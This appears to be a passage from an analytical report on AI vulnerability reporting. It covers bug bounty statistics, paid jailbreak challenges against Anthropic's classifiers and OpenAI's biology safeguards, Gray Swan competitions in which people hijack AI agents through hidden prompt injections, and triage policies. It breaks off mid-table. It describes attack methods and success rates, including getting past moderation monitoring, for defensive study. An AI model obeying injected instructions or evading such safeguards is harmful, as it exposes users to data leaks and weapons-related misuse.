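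Heise online reports that researchers also found logic errors in how Google's Gemini assistant worked on phones, which let someone get past the lock screen. The language model itself may not have failed, since any new feature that works on a locked phone can introduce a mistake in what a person is allowed to do before unlocking it. SecurityWeek lists weaknesses in Gemini on Android among the results of Google's Android programme, which paid over $2.9 million in 2025, so the $890,000 may leave out some flaws in AI products.

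### Why the counts rise and fall

A flaw appears in these totals only if someone looks for it, finds it and reports it, and a company accepts the report. The totals can therefore rise while the number of flaws stays the same. The share of HackerOne's surveyed researchers who focus on AI rose to 2.1 times its earlier level over about the same period that valid AI reports rose to 3.1 times theirs. If the hours researchers spent on AI products also rose to 2.1 times their earlier level, and each hour produced as many findings as before, the share of findings that companies accepted would have had to be only about 47 per cent higher than before to explain the whole rise in valid reports.

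Google's Tokyo event shows that the number of reports depends heavily on how much attention researchers give a product. A group of invited researchers filed half as many AI reports there as Google had received from everyone in more than a year. Gemini had surely changed in the meantime, but the reports much more likely came from inviting skilled people to test the product and offering them money.

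HackerOne has data on 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its bounties by at least 20 per cent. Valid reports fell by an average of 22 per cent from the 12 weeks before the cut to the 12 weeks after, and reports of critical flaws fell by half, although the flaws were presumably still there. The comparison has no control group, though, and a company might cut its bounties when researchers are already losing interest or the easy flaws have run out. HackerOne also benefits when customers keep their bounties high. It is still plausible that lower bounties reduce reports, and if the reverse also holds, higher payments for AI flaws would have brought in more reports of them.

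The evidence on scope is weaker. HackerOne says that programmes that updated their scope in the past six months receive more than four times as many submissions as those that last updated it over 18 months ago. A company that keeps its scope up to date probably also answers quickly and pays reliably, so the update can't explain all of the difference. Scope certainly affects which flaws are recorded, because a company that rejects reports of jailbreaks will have none among its valid reports, however many researchers find.

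The true number of flaws may still have risen. In HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, the bug hunter Justin Gardner says that companies had connected AI to far more of their working systems in the past year, and that many of the vulnerabilities come from those connections. A chatbot that can look up orders and issue refunds gives an attacker more to abuse than one that only answers questions. His explanation is convincing, and the flaws in the calendar and the coding tool fit it, but the counts don't show its effect separately from the growth in researchers, rewards and scope. To measure that effect, someone would have to give similar teams the same amount of time with a fixed set of AI products each year and compare what they found.

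### Why incident databases show different harms

Incident databases contain a different mix of problems. Piao and colleagues put 41 per cent of incidents under discrimination, toxicity or misinformation. That share can't be compared directly with the 35 per cent of growth that HackerOne attributes to safety, because HackerOne's figure is a share of one year's increase and its safety category may cover other things.

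An incident database records events that have happened, whereas a bounty programme pays people to find flaws before anyone exploits them. If a researcher reports that an email assistant can leak its user's inbox and the company fixes the flaw in time, it appears only in the bounty records. Some kinds of flaw may be common in bounty records and rare among incidents partly because the programmes lead companies to fix them before they cause harm.

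The two also rely on different people to notice a problem. Journalists can easily spot offensive output, but few users would notice that a hidden instruction had copied their files. A company that discovers such a leak has little reason to publicise it beyond what the law requires. Public databases therefore probably miss many security failures.

Flaws also differ in the proof they require. A researcher can demonstrate a data leak with two accounts and a short list of steps. To show that a model gives worse advice to women, she would need to send many pairs of questions that differ only in the user's sex and compare the answers statistically.

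A bounty programme counts a flaw once, however many people it could affect. If one weakness in an image generator let thousands of users make abusive pictures of real people, the programme would record one valid report. An AI incident database might hold a single entry about the scandal or a dozen about separate victims, depending on its editors' rules and the press coverage.

Surveys of companies about security incidents cover faults closer to those that bounty programmes pay for. HackerOne quotes an IBM finding that 97 per cent of organisations that reported an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. This would be stronger evidence that poor controls cause incidents if IBM's figure came with the equivalent one for organisations that reported no such incident. Still, bounty hunters have reported missing access controls for years, as in the invoice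 example.

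## Paid challenges to break AI safeguards

Paid challenges come closer to measuring how hard an AI system is to break than bounty totals do. The organiser sets the target, the rule for success, the prize and the deadline, and counts the participants. Anthropic and OpenAI exclude jailbreaks from their open bounty programmes, but use paid challenges to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that each work on a wide range of forbidden requests.

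### Anthropic's first two tests

In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024), Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard it had not yet released. The safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check the user's requests and the main model's output and block anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic trained them on examples that a model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The forbidden content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

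In the test described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and gave them ten questions that the model was supposed to refuse. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as the average answer from a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak had to get passing answers to all ten questions. For most of the test, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic counted 183 participants as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times.

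These participants worked for an estimated 4,720 hours over two months. The 90 per cent interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, consistent with Anthropic's more cautious figure of "over 3,000". They submitted 113 reports, but none contained answers to all ten questions. Anthropic paid $95,000, almost all of it for partial successes.

Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, but none contained more than five answers that matched an unguarded model's detail. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. The result depends partly on which questions Anthropic chose, because a list of only the easier ones might have led to a universal jailbreak.

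The researchers judged that many high-scoring answers were less useful than they looked, because participants had found ways to satisfy the marking scheme. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had set up the system and didn't count it. Excluding it is fair in a test of the classifiers alone, but a real attacker could have exploited the mistake.

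The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, since it would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refuses nearly half of all requests will also stop many attacks. Anthropic then built an improved version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 per cent more computing power. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The paper's summary mentions both the thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak, which came from testing the prototype, and the low refusal rate, which was measured on the improved version.

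Anthropic opened its second test to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, the guarded model withstood attacks for five days. In the last two days, four participants or teams got it to answer all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that was borderline universal. The other two used several jailbreaks each, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

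| | First test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | 405 invited people | Anyone |
| System | Prototype that refused about 44% of traffic | Apparently the improved version |
| Questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| People counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |
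| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The 339 participants in the public challenge held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Anthropic's chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count seems to leave out anyone who tried and never got past that question.

Anthropic added prize money only on the third day, offering $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later gave the other two winners a total of $25,000.

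The public challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find that out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. Still, the challenge showed that outsiders with quick feedback could take less than a week to break what was probably a much more practical system.

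### Later classifiers and the current programme

In May 2025, Anthropic ran another invite-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). When it ended, participants moved on to the new Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four systems, three of which guarded those models. A jailbreak counts as high-risk in the paper if it gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of eight questions. The last column counts the jailbreaks that did so for all eight.

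| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap check first, better check if suspicious | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The production system first checks the model's internal activity, using very little computing power, and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. It increases computing use by about 1 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system.

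Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak for the production system depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define one as a method that works consistently on a majority of the target questions in a field. The one high-risk jailbreak got answers to at least six of the eight questions, which is a majority, but the paper reports no universal jailbreak because none got answers to all eight. The stricter rule is defensible, since building a weapon takes many steps and an attacker would need help with most of them. But readers who see only the headline result won't know how close one method came.

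Nobody in the bounty answered all eight questions on the third system, but according to a footnote in the same paper, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is direct evidence that a bounty can miss jailbreaks that more determined people find.

Anthropic now runs its jailbreak bounty continuously and pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Accepted participants get free access to the newest model with its current classifiers, so they test the safeguards that customers have. The company alone judges how detailed and accurate the answers produced by a jailbreak are. It also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

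In July 2026 Anthropic opened a separate HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that unlock dangerous hacking abilities in Claude Fable 5. The programme followed a dispute over one such jailbreak, which came from Amazon researchers. On 12 June the US government had put export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users until 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic officials called the jailbreak relatively simple and possible with other models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response was disproportionate.

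There was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic proposed one along with the new programme. Its draft scale runs from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0, regardless of the other factors.

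A jailbreak's rating can therefore fall because other tools have gained the same ability, even if the model behaves as before. Anthropic gives the example of jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. This would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but every scanner now detects it. The approach makes sense for estimating harm, but it also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute, which was partly about whether other models could do the same.

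Models can also be compared by testing them against known jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 jailbreaks known to the bounty programme 0DIN worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished. The fall is encouraging, but a model that resists known jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to new ones, which researchers look for in the paid challenges.

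### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a similar series since July 2025. Participants look for a single prompt that gets a model to answer every question on a fixed list, starting from an empty chat.

| Target | Dates | Questions | Reward for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Testing from 29 July 2025 | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| GPT-5 | Testing from 16 September 2025 | Ten, biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
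| GPT-5.5 | Applications from 23 April 2026, testing until 27 July | Five, biology | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| GPT-5.6 onwards | Continuous from July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 |

The rules changed a little from one bounty to the next. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept that prize but required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation, so participants had to get past the company's monitoring as well as the model's refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) dropped the $10,000 prize and covered the model only in the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so a result would not automatically apply to GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT.

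In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuous private programme and doubled the $25,000 reward. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say whether anyone had won the original reward, how many people had taken part or how long they had worked. Its announcements for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 give no results from the earlier bounties either. A company might double a prize because nobody has won it, or because it now thinks the discovery is worth more. The bounties may have taught OpenAI a great deal, but without published results they give outsiders no evidence that its safeguards work.

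### Competitions to hijack AI agents

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to make AI agents break their rules, often by prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025, which offered $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The 44 scenarios gave each agent simulated tools and a policy, such as a rule that a medical assistant must not show one patient another's records. AI systems judged the attempts, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes settled appeals.

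More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4 per cent of the total, and every model failed in every scenario. The paper reports a higher average success rate, 12.7 per cent, because it divides successes by user sessions, each of which can presumably include several attempts. By this measure, the success rate was 27.1 per cent for instructions hidden in material that the agent read and 5.7 per cent for direct requests.

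*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller follow-up competition with a stricter rule. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

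These rates don't predict how often real attacks would work. Participants had the advantage of being able to read the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack and knowing exactly which action to trigger. But the rates count every failed draft, while a criminal would use only the version that worked. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, 2.5 per cent worked on Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent on the weakest model. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and all are now old.

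The number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. None of the models came close to withstanding every attack, which would have been much stronger evidence that a model's safeguards work than withstanding a few hundred hours of testing.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026. The largest contest began in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling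 a chatbot. If so, later contests could produce fewer successful attacks partly because fewer capable people enter.

### What a null result can show

When nobody succeeds, a simple calculation gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. Suppose each of *n* people has the same chance *p* of finding a universal jailbreak, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

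(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

For Anthropic's first test, the likely upper limit on the success rate is 3/183, or 1.6 per cent. Up to 16 in every 1,000 similar people might therefore still have found a universal jailbreak, and any one of them could have shared it with everyone else.

In the public challenge, one participant or team in 339 found a clear universal jailbreak. If the prototype in the first test had been equally easy to break, there would still have been a 58 per cent chance, or (338/339)¹⁸³, that all 183 people would fail. Their failure alone therefore doesn't show that the prototype was harder to break, though it probably was, because it refused so much.

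The limit of 1.6 per cent is too optimistic because it rests on doubtful assumptions. Participants know many of the same published methods, so a method that fails for one person will probably fail for the next. People also differ greatly in skill. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few people had a disproportionate influence on the results of the competition they studied. Five families of nearly identical attacks worked across several models and scenarios, and four of those families each came from a single person.

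The table shows how much these problems could matter. The figures of 30 and ten are invented. The limits use the exact formula because 3/*n* overstates them when *n* is small.

| Assumption about the first test | *n* | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| All 183 people made independent attempts | 183 | 1.6% |
| Shared methods made them equivalent to 30 independent attempts | 30 | 9.5% |
| Only ten people had the necessary skill | 10 | 26% of people with that skill |

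Modest prizes also weaken the result because they affect how long people keep trying. Anthropic's $95,000 is about $20 per estimated hour, a third of the $60 that Lin and colleagues gave for a professional tester. Active participants spent about 26 hours each on average, while the universal jailbreak of the second system in Cunningham and colleagues' study took 100 hours. A test in which most people stop long before 100 hours provides little evidence about attackers who keep going.

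OpenAI's early bounties had an extra disincentive, since only the first universal jailbreak earned the full prize. If 50 equally skilled people compete for one prize of $25,000, each can expect $500 on average, even if someone is certain to win. The same people could look for ordinary security flaws in OpenAI's products, for which Pogorelec reports a maximum reward of $172,000. Curiosity or reputation motivates some participants, but people with rare skills can earn more from other work.

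The improvement in Anthropic's later classifiers is also less certain than it looks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none, and 1.1 jailbreaks that answered all eight questions, with a 32 per cent chance of none. Anthropic had also changed half of the questions and some of the rewards between the two challenges. The production system may well be stronger, as its design and the automated tests suggest, but the bounty results alone could easily be due to luck.

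### Confidentiality

OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their private programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers the jailbreaks, the questions, the details of the classifiers and the identities of other participants. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", which apparently prevents participants from even announcing that they broke the safeguards.

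Outsiders therefore can't repeat the tests and have to trust Anthropic on several decisions that affect the result. The company chose the questions, set the pass mark, ruled out the report that exploited the company's own mistake, and decided which of the four winners in February had a universal jailbreak. Its explanations are sensible and it published several unflattering results, but a company that wants to release a model has an interest in a null result.

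The same difficulty arises when someone publicly claims a jailbreak. In June 2026, according to Kovacs, Anthropic responded to one such claim by saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. To settle such a dispute, an outsider would need the prompts, proof of which model produced the outputs, and enough expertise to judge how dangerous the outputs were.

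There are still strong reasons for secrecy. Sharma and colleagues left details out of their paper to protect the system. Gray Swan's researchers keep most successful attacks private to prevent misuse, and because developers could otherwise train their models to resist the published attacks while leaving them vulnerable to similar ones. Their results support the concern about misuse, since attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

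Organisers can let outsiders check results without publishing the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues released the software for their competition and 95 attacks that worked on an open-weight model but not on any closed one. They gave the full data to the British and American government institutes. Anthropic and OpenAI could let the same institutes examine the questions, grading and rejected reports from their private bounties, and confirm whether anyone had won.

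Much of the missing information isn't dangerous. Three days after its public challenge ended, Anthropic published the number of participants, their estimated hours and the number who had answered every question. It named the winners the following week. OpenAI could publish the same figures for its biology bounties without revealing any prompts.

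## What organisations have changed and what the evidence supports

Organisations that receive too many reports have mostly responded by making reports harder to submit or poor reports less profitable. They have published a lot about their new rules but very little about the results. HackerOne has published the most about results, but it introduced several measures within a few months, so its figures can't show which ones worked.

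### Proof of concept

Requiring a proof of concept moves work from the recipient to the sender, who has to get the attack working and may discover that the flaw doesn't exist. In May 2026 GitHub said it would treat a report as incomplete if the researcher wrote that a flaw "could lead to" some harm without showing it. GitHub welcomes AI tools but expects researchers to check the tools' output. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) requires a simple, reproducible test case for any Firefox flaw to earn a reward. Apple asks for a working exploit and tells researchers to avoid long descriptions written by AI. According to CSO Online, Google began in March to ask for more evidence in some tiers of its open-source programme, either a patch that the project had already merged or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service.

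This requirement has better evidence than any of the others. Liu and colleagues found that AI help with reproduction was associated with higher odds of a valid report. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 AI agents, some of them assigned to attack the claim, all endorsed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Elastic tries to reproduce about 40 per cent of the reports that pass its AI analysis, and only about half of those attempts confirm the flaw. When an attempt fails, it is often because the researcher tested an old version that Elastic had since patched.

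A proof of concept is of little use unless the recipient runs it, because even a fake report can include one, as the curl report of May 2025 did. Running a stranger's attack code is risky, so Elastic runs such code on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes.

This rule makes honest researchers spend more time on their reports, because a flaw that depends on rare timing can be real and still take days to demonstrate. Mozilla gives reports without credible evidence a much lower priority but leaves them in the queue. A programme that closes all such reports will miss some real flaws, and none of these organisations has said how many.

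### Identity verification

Both big platforms now check researchers' identities before they can submit to paid programmes. In March 2026 Bugcrowd reported that its queues had grown by more than 334 per cent in three weeks. It traced part of the growth to security firms that sent thin reports from many accounts, apparently to train AI systems on Bugcrowd's decisions about which reports were valid. Other reports came from novices running AI agents and from automated pipelines.

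Identity checks should work against the firms with many accounts and against people who return under a new name after a ban. Such returns had made Stenberg's bans at curl ineffective. The checks do much less to stop a novice who sends bad reports under her own name.

HackerOne began requiring verification between July and September, but Lee reports more submissions in that quarter than in the one before, so there is no sign in the figures that verification stopped the growth. The total might have been higher without the checks, and it may include unpaid disclosure programmes, which don't require verification.

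According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, researchers whose documents the company's verification partner doesn't support are ineligible, with no exceptions. Under-18s have to ask for an alternative. Everyone else must show a physical document, switch off any VPN and repeat the process every year. An organisation whose only reporting channel is a paid programme may therefore never hear from researchers whose documents aren't supported.

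### Reputation thresholds, caps and deposits

A reputation threshold uses a researcher's past results to decide whether she may submit again. GitHub's public programme has had one since July and allows newcomers up to four submissions. If each of a newcomer's reports has a 25 per cent chance of being valid, there is a 32 per cent chance that all four are invalid (0.75⁴). The 25 per cent figure covers all submissions, including slop, so a careful newcomer should do better. Some capable people will still use up their allowance on reports that looked reasonable. Zheng and colleagues found that past verdicts tend to favour researchers who already have a good reputation.

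Bugcrowd's March rules call for a review after ten invalid reports in a row, and a 30-day suspension if the cause was unchecked AI output. A researcher with a 25 per cent success rate has about a 6 per cent chance that their first ten reports will all be invalid. Bugcrowd's May summary described a harsher rule, listing bans for accounts "submitting ≥10 invalid reports". Someone who has sent 200 reports could easily have ten invalid ones in total without ever having ten in a row.

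Bugcrowd also limits how many reports a poorly performing account can have open at once, and Apple caps open reports too. Slow triage makes such a cap stricter, perhaps more than the organisation realises. With a cap of five, a researcher can send about five reports a month if triage takes 30 days, but 50 if it takes three. Limiting only accounts with poor results, as Bugcrowd does, seems better aimed than a cap that also stops productive researchers, as Apple's did with Bynario.

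Deposits are rarer, but *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites a scheme at Cantina, a security platform. Suppose a researcher gets her deposit *D* back only if her report is valid, and then also earns a reward *R*. If we ignore the value of her time, she gains on average by submitting when her chance of being right is above *D*/(*R* + *D*). With a $50 deposit and GitHub's public rates, that threshold is 17 per cent for a low-severity flaw ($250) but only 0.5 per cent for a critical one ($10,000). A flat deposit would therefore deter honest people with small findings more than gamblers who call everything critical. Charging a larger deposit for higher claimed severity would fix that, though a researcher with little money might then be unable to report the worst flaws.

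### Automatic closure

HackerOne's AI agents now process close to 50 per cent of all reports, according to Lee. They close clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that are informative or not applicable. In October 2026, about 2.4 times as many reports moved from "new" towards a verdict as the year before. HackerOne validated 92 per cent of new critical reports within 24 hours that month.

These are good results for a company under such pressure, but report volume in the third quarter was 2.3 times the previous year's, and throughput had roughly kept pace with submissions. If agents handle half of the reports, people still have to handle about 1.15 times as many as HackerOne received in total a year earlier. HackerOne also hired more triage staff, so the agents weren't solely responsible for the results.

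The most important missing figure is the rate at which the agents wrongly close reports. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but gives neither error rate. Suppose the agents handle 500 of every 1,000 reports and wrongly close 2 per cent of those, or ten. If 250 of the 1,000 are valid and all ten errors are among them, the programme loses 4 per cent of its valid reports. At an error rate of 5 per cent, it loses 10 per cent. People might do no better, but the harm depends on the agents' actual error rate, which can't be worked out from a comparison with people.

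Elastic reports that its triage system agreed with human decisions 85 per cent of the time on 764 old reports with known outcomes. On a smaller sample of 300, its accuracy was 84 per cent and its precision, the share of the reports it favoured that people had accepted, was 68 per cent. Elastic doesn't give the share of valid reports that the system missed, but a rough estimate is possible if we assume it rejected about 70 per cent of the sample, as it normally does. For every 1,000 reports, it would have favoured 300 and been right about 204 of them, which leaves 96 errors. An accuracy of 84 per cent means 160 errors in total, so the other 64 would be valid reports it rejected, or 24 per cent of the 268 valid reports.

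The estimate depends heavily on the assumption. If the system favoured 40 per cent of the sample, it missed only about 11 per cent of the valid reports. In either case, a system with an overall accuracy between 80 and 90 per cent can still miss many valid reports. Elastic's staff say they aren't comfortable letting AI close reports, although HackerOne's AI screens Elastic's submissions first. Intigriti, a rival of HackerOne, also keeps people involved, partly to avoid closing reports by mistake.

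The agents may also mislabel new findings as duplicates. HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* reports that 80 to 95 per cent of the duplicates its agent suggested were correct, so 5 to 20 per cent were wrong. People reviewed those suggestions, and HackerOne may have improved the agent before letting it close reports without review.

If a researcher comments on an automatically closed report, a person reviews it, and the customer can reopen it. The researcher can also ask HackerOne to mediate, as described in GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)*. This is a sensible safeguard, but the number of successful appeals would understate the errors because some researchers give up. Analysts could measure errors better by reviewing a random sample of closed reports without seeing the agent's verdict. If they found no mistakes in 300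 reports, the true error rate would probably be below 1 per cent. HackerOne could do this in a few weeks and publish the result.

### Private programmes and lower rewards

GitHub has combined an invite-only programme with lower public rewards. GitHub (2026) says its queue of submissions was growing and it wanted to cut noise and give serious researchers faster answers. Public rates fell by at least half at every severity, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). The public programme used to pay $20,000 to more than $30,000 for a critical flaw and now pays a fixed $10,000. GitHub says the earlier reward ranges had created uncertainty for researchers and extra work for its staff. Researchers now receive merchandise for findings without significant security impact, even if those findings lead GitHub to change its code or documentation.

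The invite-only rates are three to four times the public ones. A researcher who qualifies with four medium-severity flaws earns $8,000 for them, while an established member would get $30,000 for the same work. GitHub hopes the public programme will supply new members, but newcomers now have less reason to start. GitHub hasn't published results, so nobody outside the company can tell whether noise fell by more than useful reports did.

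The surge at HackerOne was smaller for private programmes, and curl's experience suggests that lower rewards reduce the number of low-quality reports. But when programmes on HackerOne cut their bounties, valid reports fell too, especially reports of critical flaws.

An organisation can avoid some of that loss by cutting rewards only for findings that have become easy to produce. Google lowered many rewards for Chrome flaws in 2026 but kept up to $250,000 for a full chain of exploits, and it expected its total payments to rise, according to Kovacs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that more programmes will do this, paying little for unproven suspicions and a premium for checked findings that come with a fix. The prediction rests on an economic argument that the paper doesn't test, but it fits what Google and GitHub have done.

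After researchers began reporting flaws just before Mozilla's own tools found them, Mozilla reserved a seven-day window for those tools. As a result, a researcher who is first to find a real flaw may now earn no bounty.

### Payment for fixes

Google is also trying to pay for fixes. Markovic reports that when Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, it pointed researchers to other programmes, including Patch Rewards, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. According to Security Affairs, Google's Android and Chrome programmes now favour reports with proof and, ideally, a suggested fix.

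A good patch saves maintainers work, while even an accurate report adds to it. But somebody still has to review the patch, and Heldt and colleagues found that AI repairs can stop one attack and leave another open. Requiring a patch also favours people who can write code in an unfamiliar project over those who are only good at finding flaws. No published result shows whether paying for patches reduces the total work per flaw.

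### Why the backlog grows while repairs get faster

Faster triage delivers confirmed flaws to engineers sooner, but if the engineers can't keep up, reports wait for a fix instead of for triage. HackerOne found that the average time to resolve a valid report fell from 135 to 62 days in two years, while the number of open valid reports rose by 131 per cent. For critical flaws alone, resolution time fell by 61 per cent and the backlog rose by 123 per cent.

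Both changes can happen without anyone working faster. Suppose a team receives 20 valid reports a month, fixes 20 in order of arrival and has 90 open. Each new report waits four and a half months. Then arrivals rise to 25 a month, 20 of them easy to fix and five difficult, and the team starts to fix only the easy ones. If 40 of the 90 open reports are easy, a new easy report waits two months, while the backlog of difficult reports grows by five a month.

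| | Before | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports arriving each month | 20 | 25 |
| Reports fixed each month | 20 | 20 |
| Average wait of the reports it fixes | 4.5 months | 2 months |
| Open reports | 90 | 210 |

The team fixes the same number of reports as before, but its backlog has grown by 133 per cent and its average resolution time has more than halved. The average fell because it excludes reports that are still open. If the team now spent a month on its 20 oldest reports, that month's average would rise to more than two years, and a manager who watched only the average would think the team had got worse.

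HackerOne's customers may well be working faster too, but that alone is unlikely to explain the figures. In a stable queue, the number of open reports is roughly the number fixed each month times the average wait. Teams would have to fix about five times as many reports for the backlog to be 2.31 times as large while the wait is 0.46 times as long, but HackerOne's yearly total of valid reports rose by only about 9 per cent between its last two editions. Most likely, teams fix some reports quickly and leave others for a very long time. The share of reports fixed within six months of arrival would be a better measure, and in the example it falls from 100 to 80 per cent.

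Old reports waiting in a backlog are a growing risk, because if one researcher's AI tool can find a flaw, an attacker's probably can too. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, cites an estimate that attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists. That average presumably covers only flaws that attackers did exploit, and many of the flaws in a backlog will never interest an attacker.

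### Advice for organisations that deploy generative AI

Most organisations that deploy generative AI build a product on someone else's model and have a small security team. The table lists what they need to handle outside reports and how well the evidence supports each piece of advice.

| Advice | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publish one reporting channel that outsiders can find | Piao and colleagues found none at 96 of 264 AI vendors; Longpre and colleagues found that several addresses confuse researchers | Data |
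| State a position on each kind of AI flaw | Only 48 of the 264 vendors mention AI flaws, but nobody has measured the effect of doing so | Judgement |
| Ask for a reproduction | Liu and colleagues' odds ratios; Elastic's attempts to reproduce reports | Data, though not from experiments |
| Set a reproducibility threshold for variable outputs | Probability shows what a threshold will miss, but the right level depends on the harm | Judgement |
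| Arrange a route to the model's supplier | Developers told Longpre and colleagues which details they need | Data on the details, judgement on the rest |
| Offer safe harbour | Many researchers fear bans and lawsuits, but no study here measures how many more reports a promise brings | Judgement |
| Have staff to fix what people find | HackerOne's backlog; curl's workload | Data |

Organisations can take vulnerability reports without paying for them. The computing-education organisation CodeAI has paused its paid programme but still takes reports by email. It asks for reproduction steps, a minimal proof of concept and the date of the test, and it promises safe harbour. People who can't pass a platform's identity check can also report by email.

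### A customer-service agent that reads email

Suppose a furniture shop has an AI agent that reads incoming email, looks up orders, replies to customers and issues small refunds. Anyone can send it text. The shop might publish the following positions, which are a matter of judgement.

| Report | Position |
|---|---|
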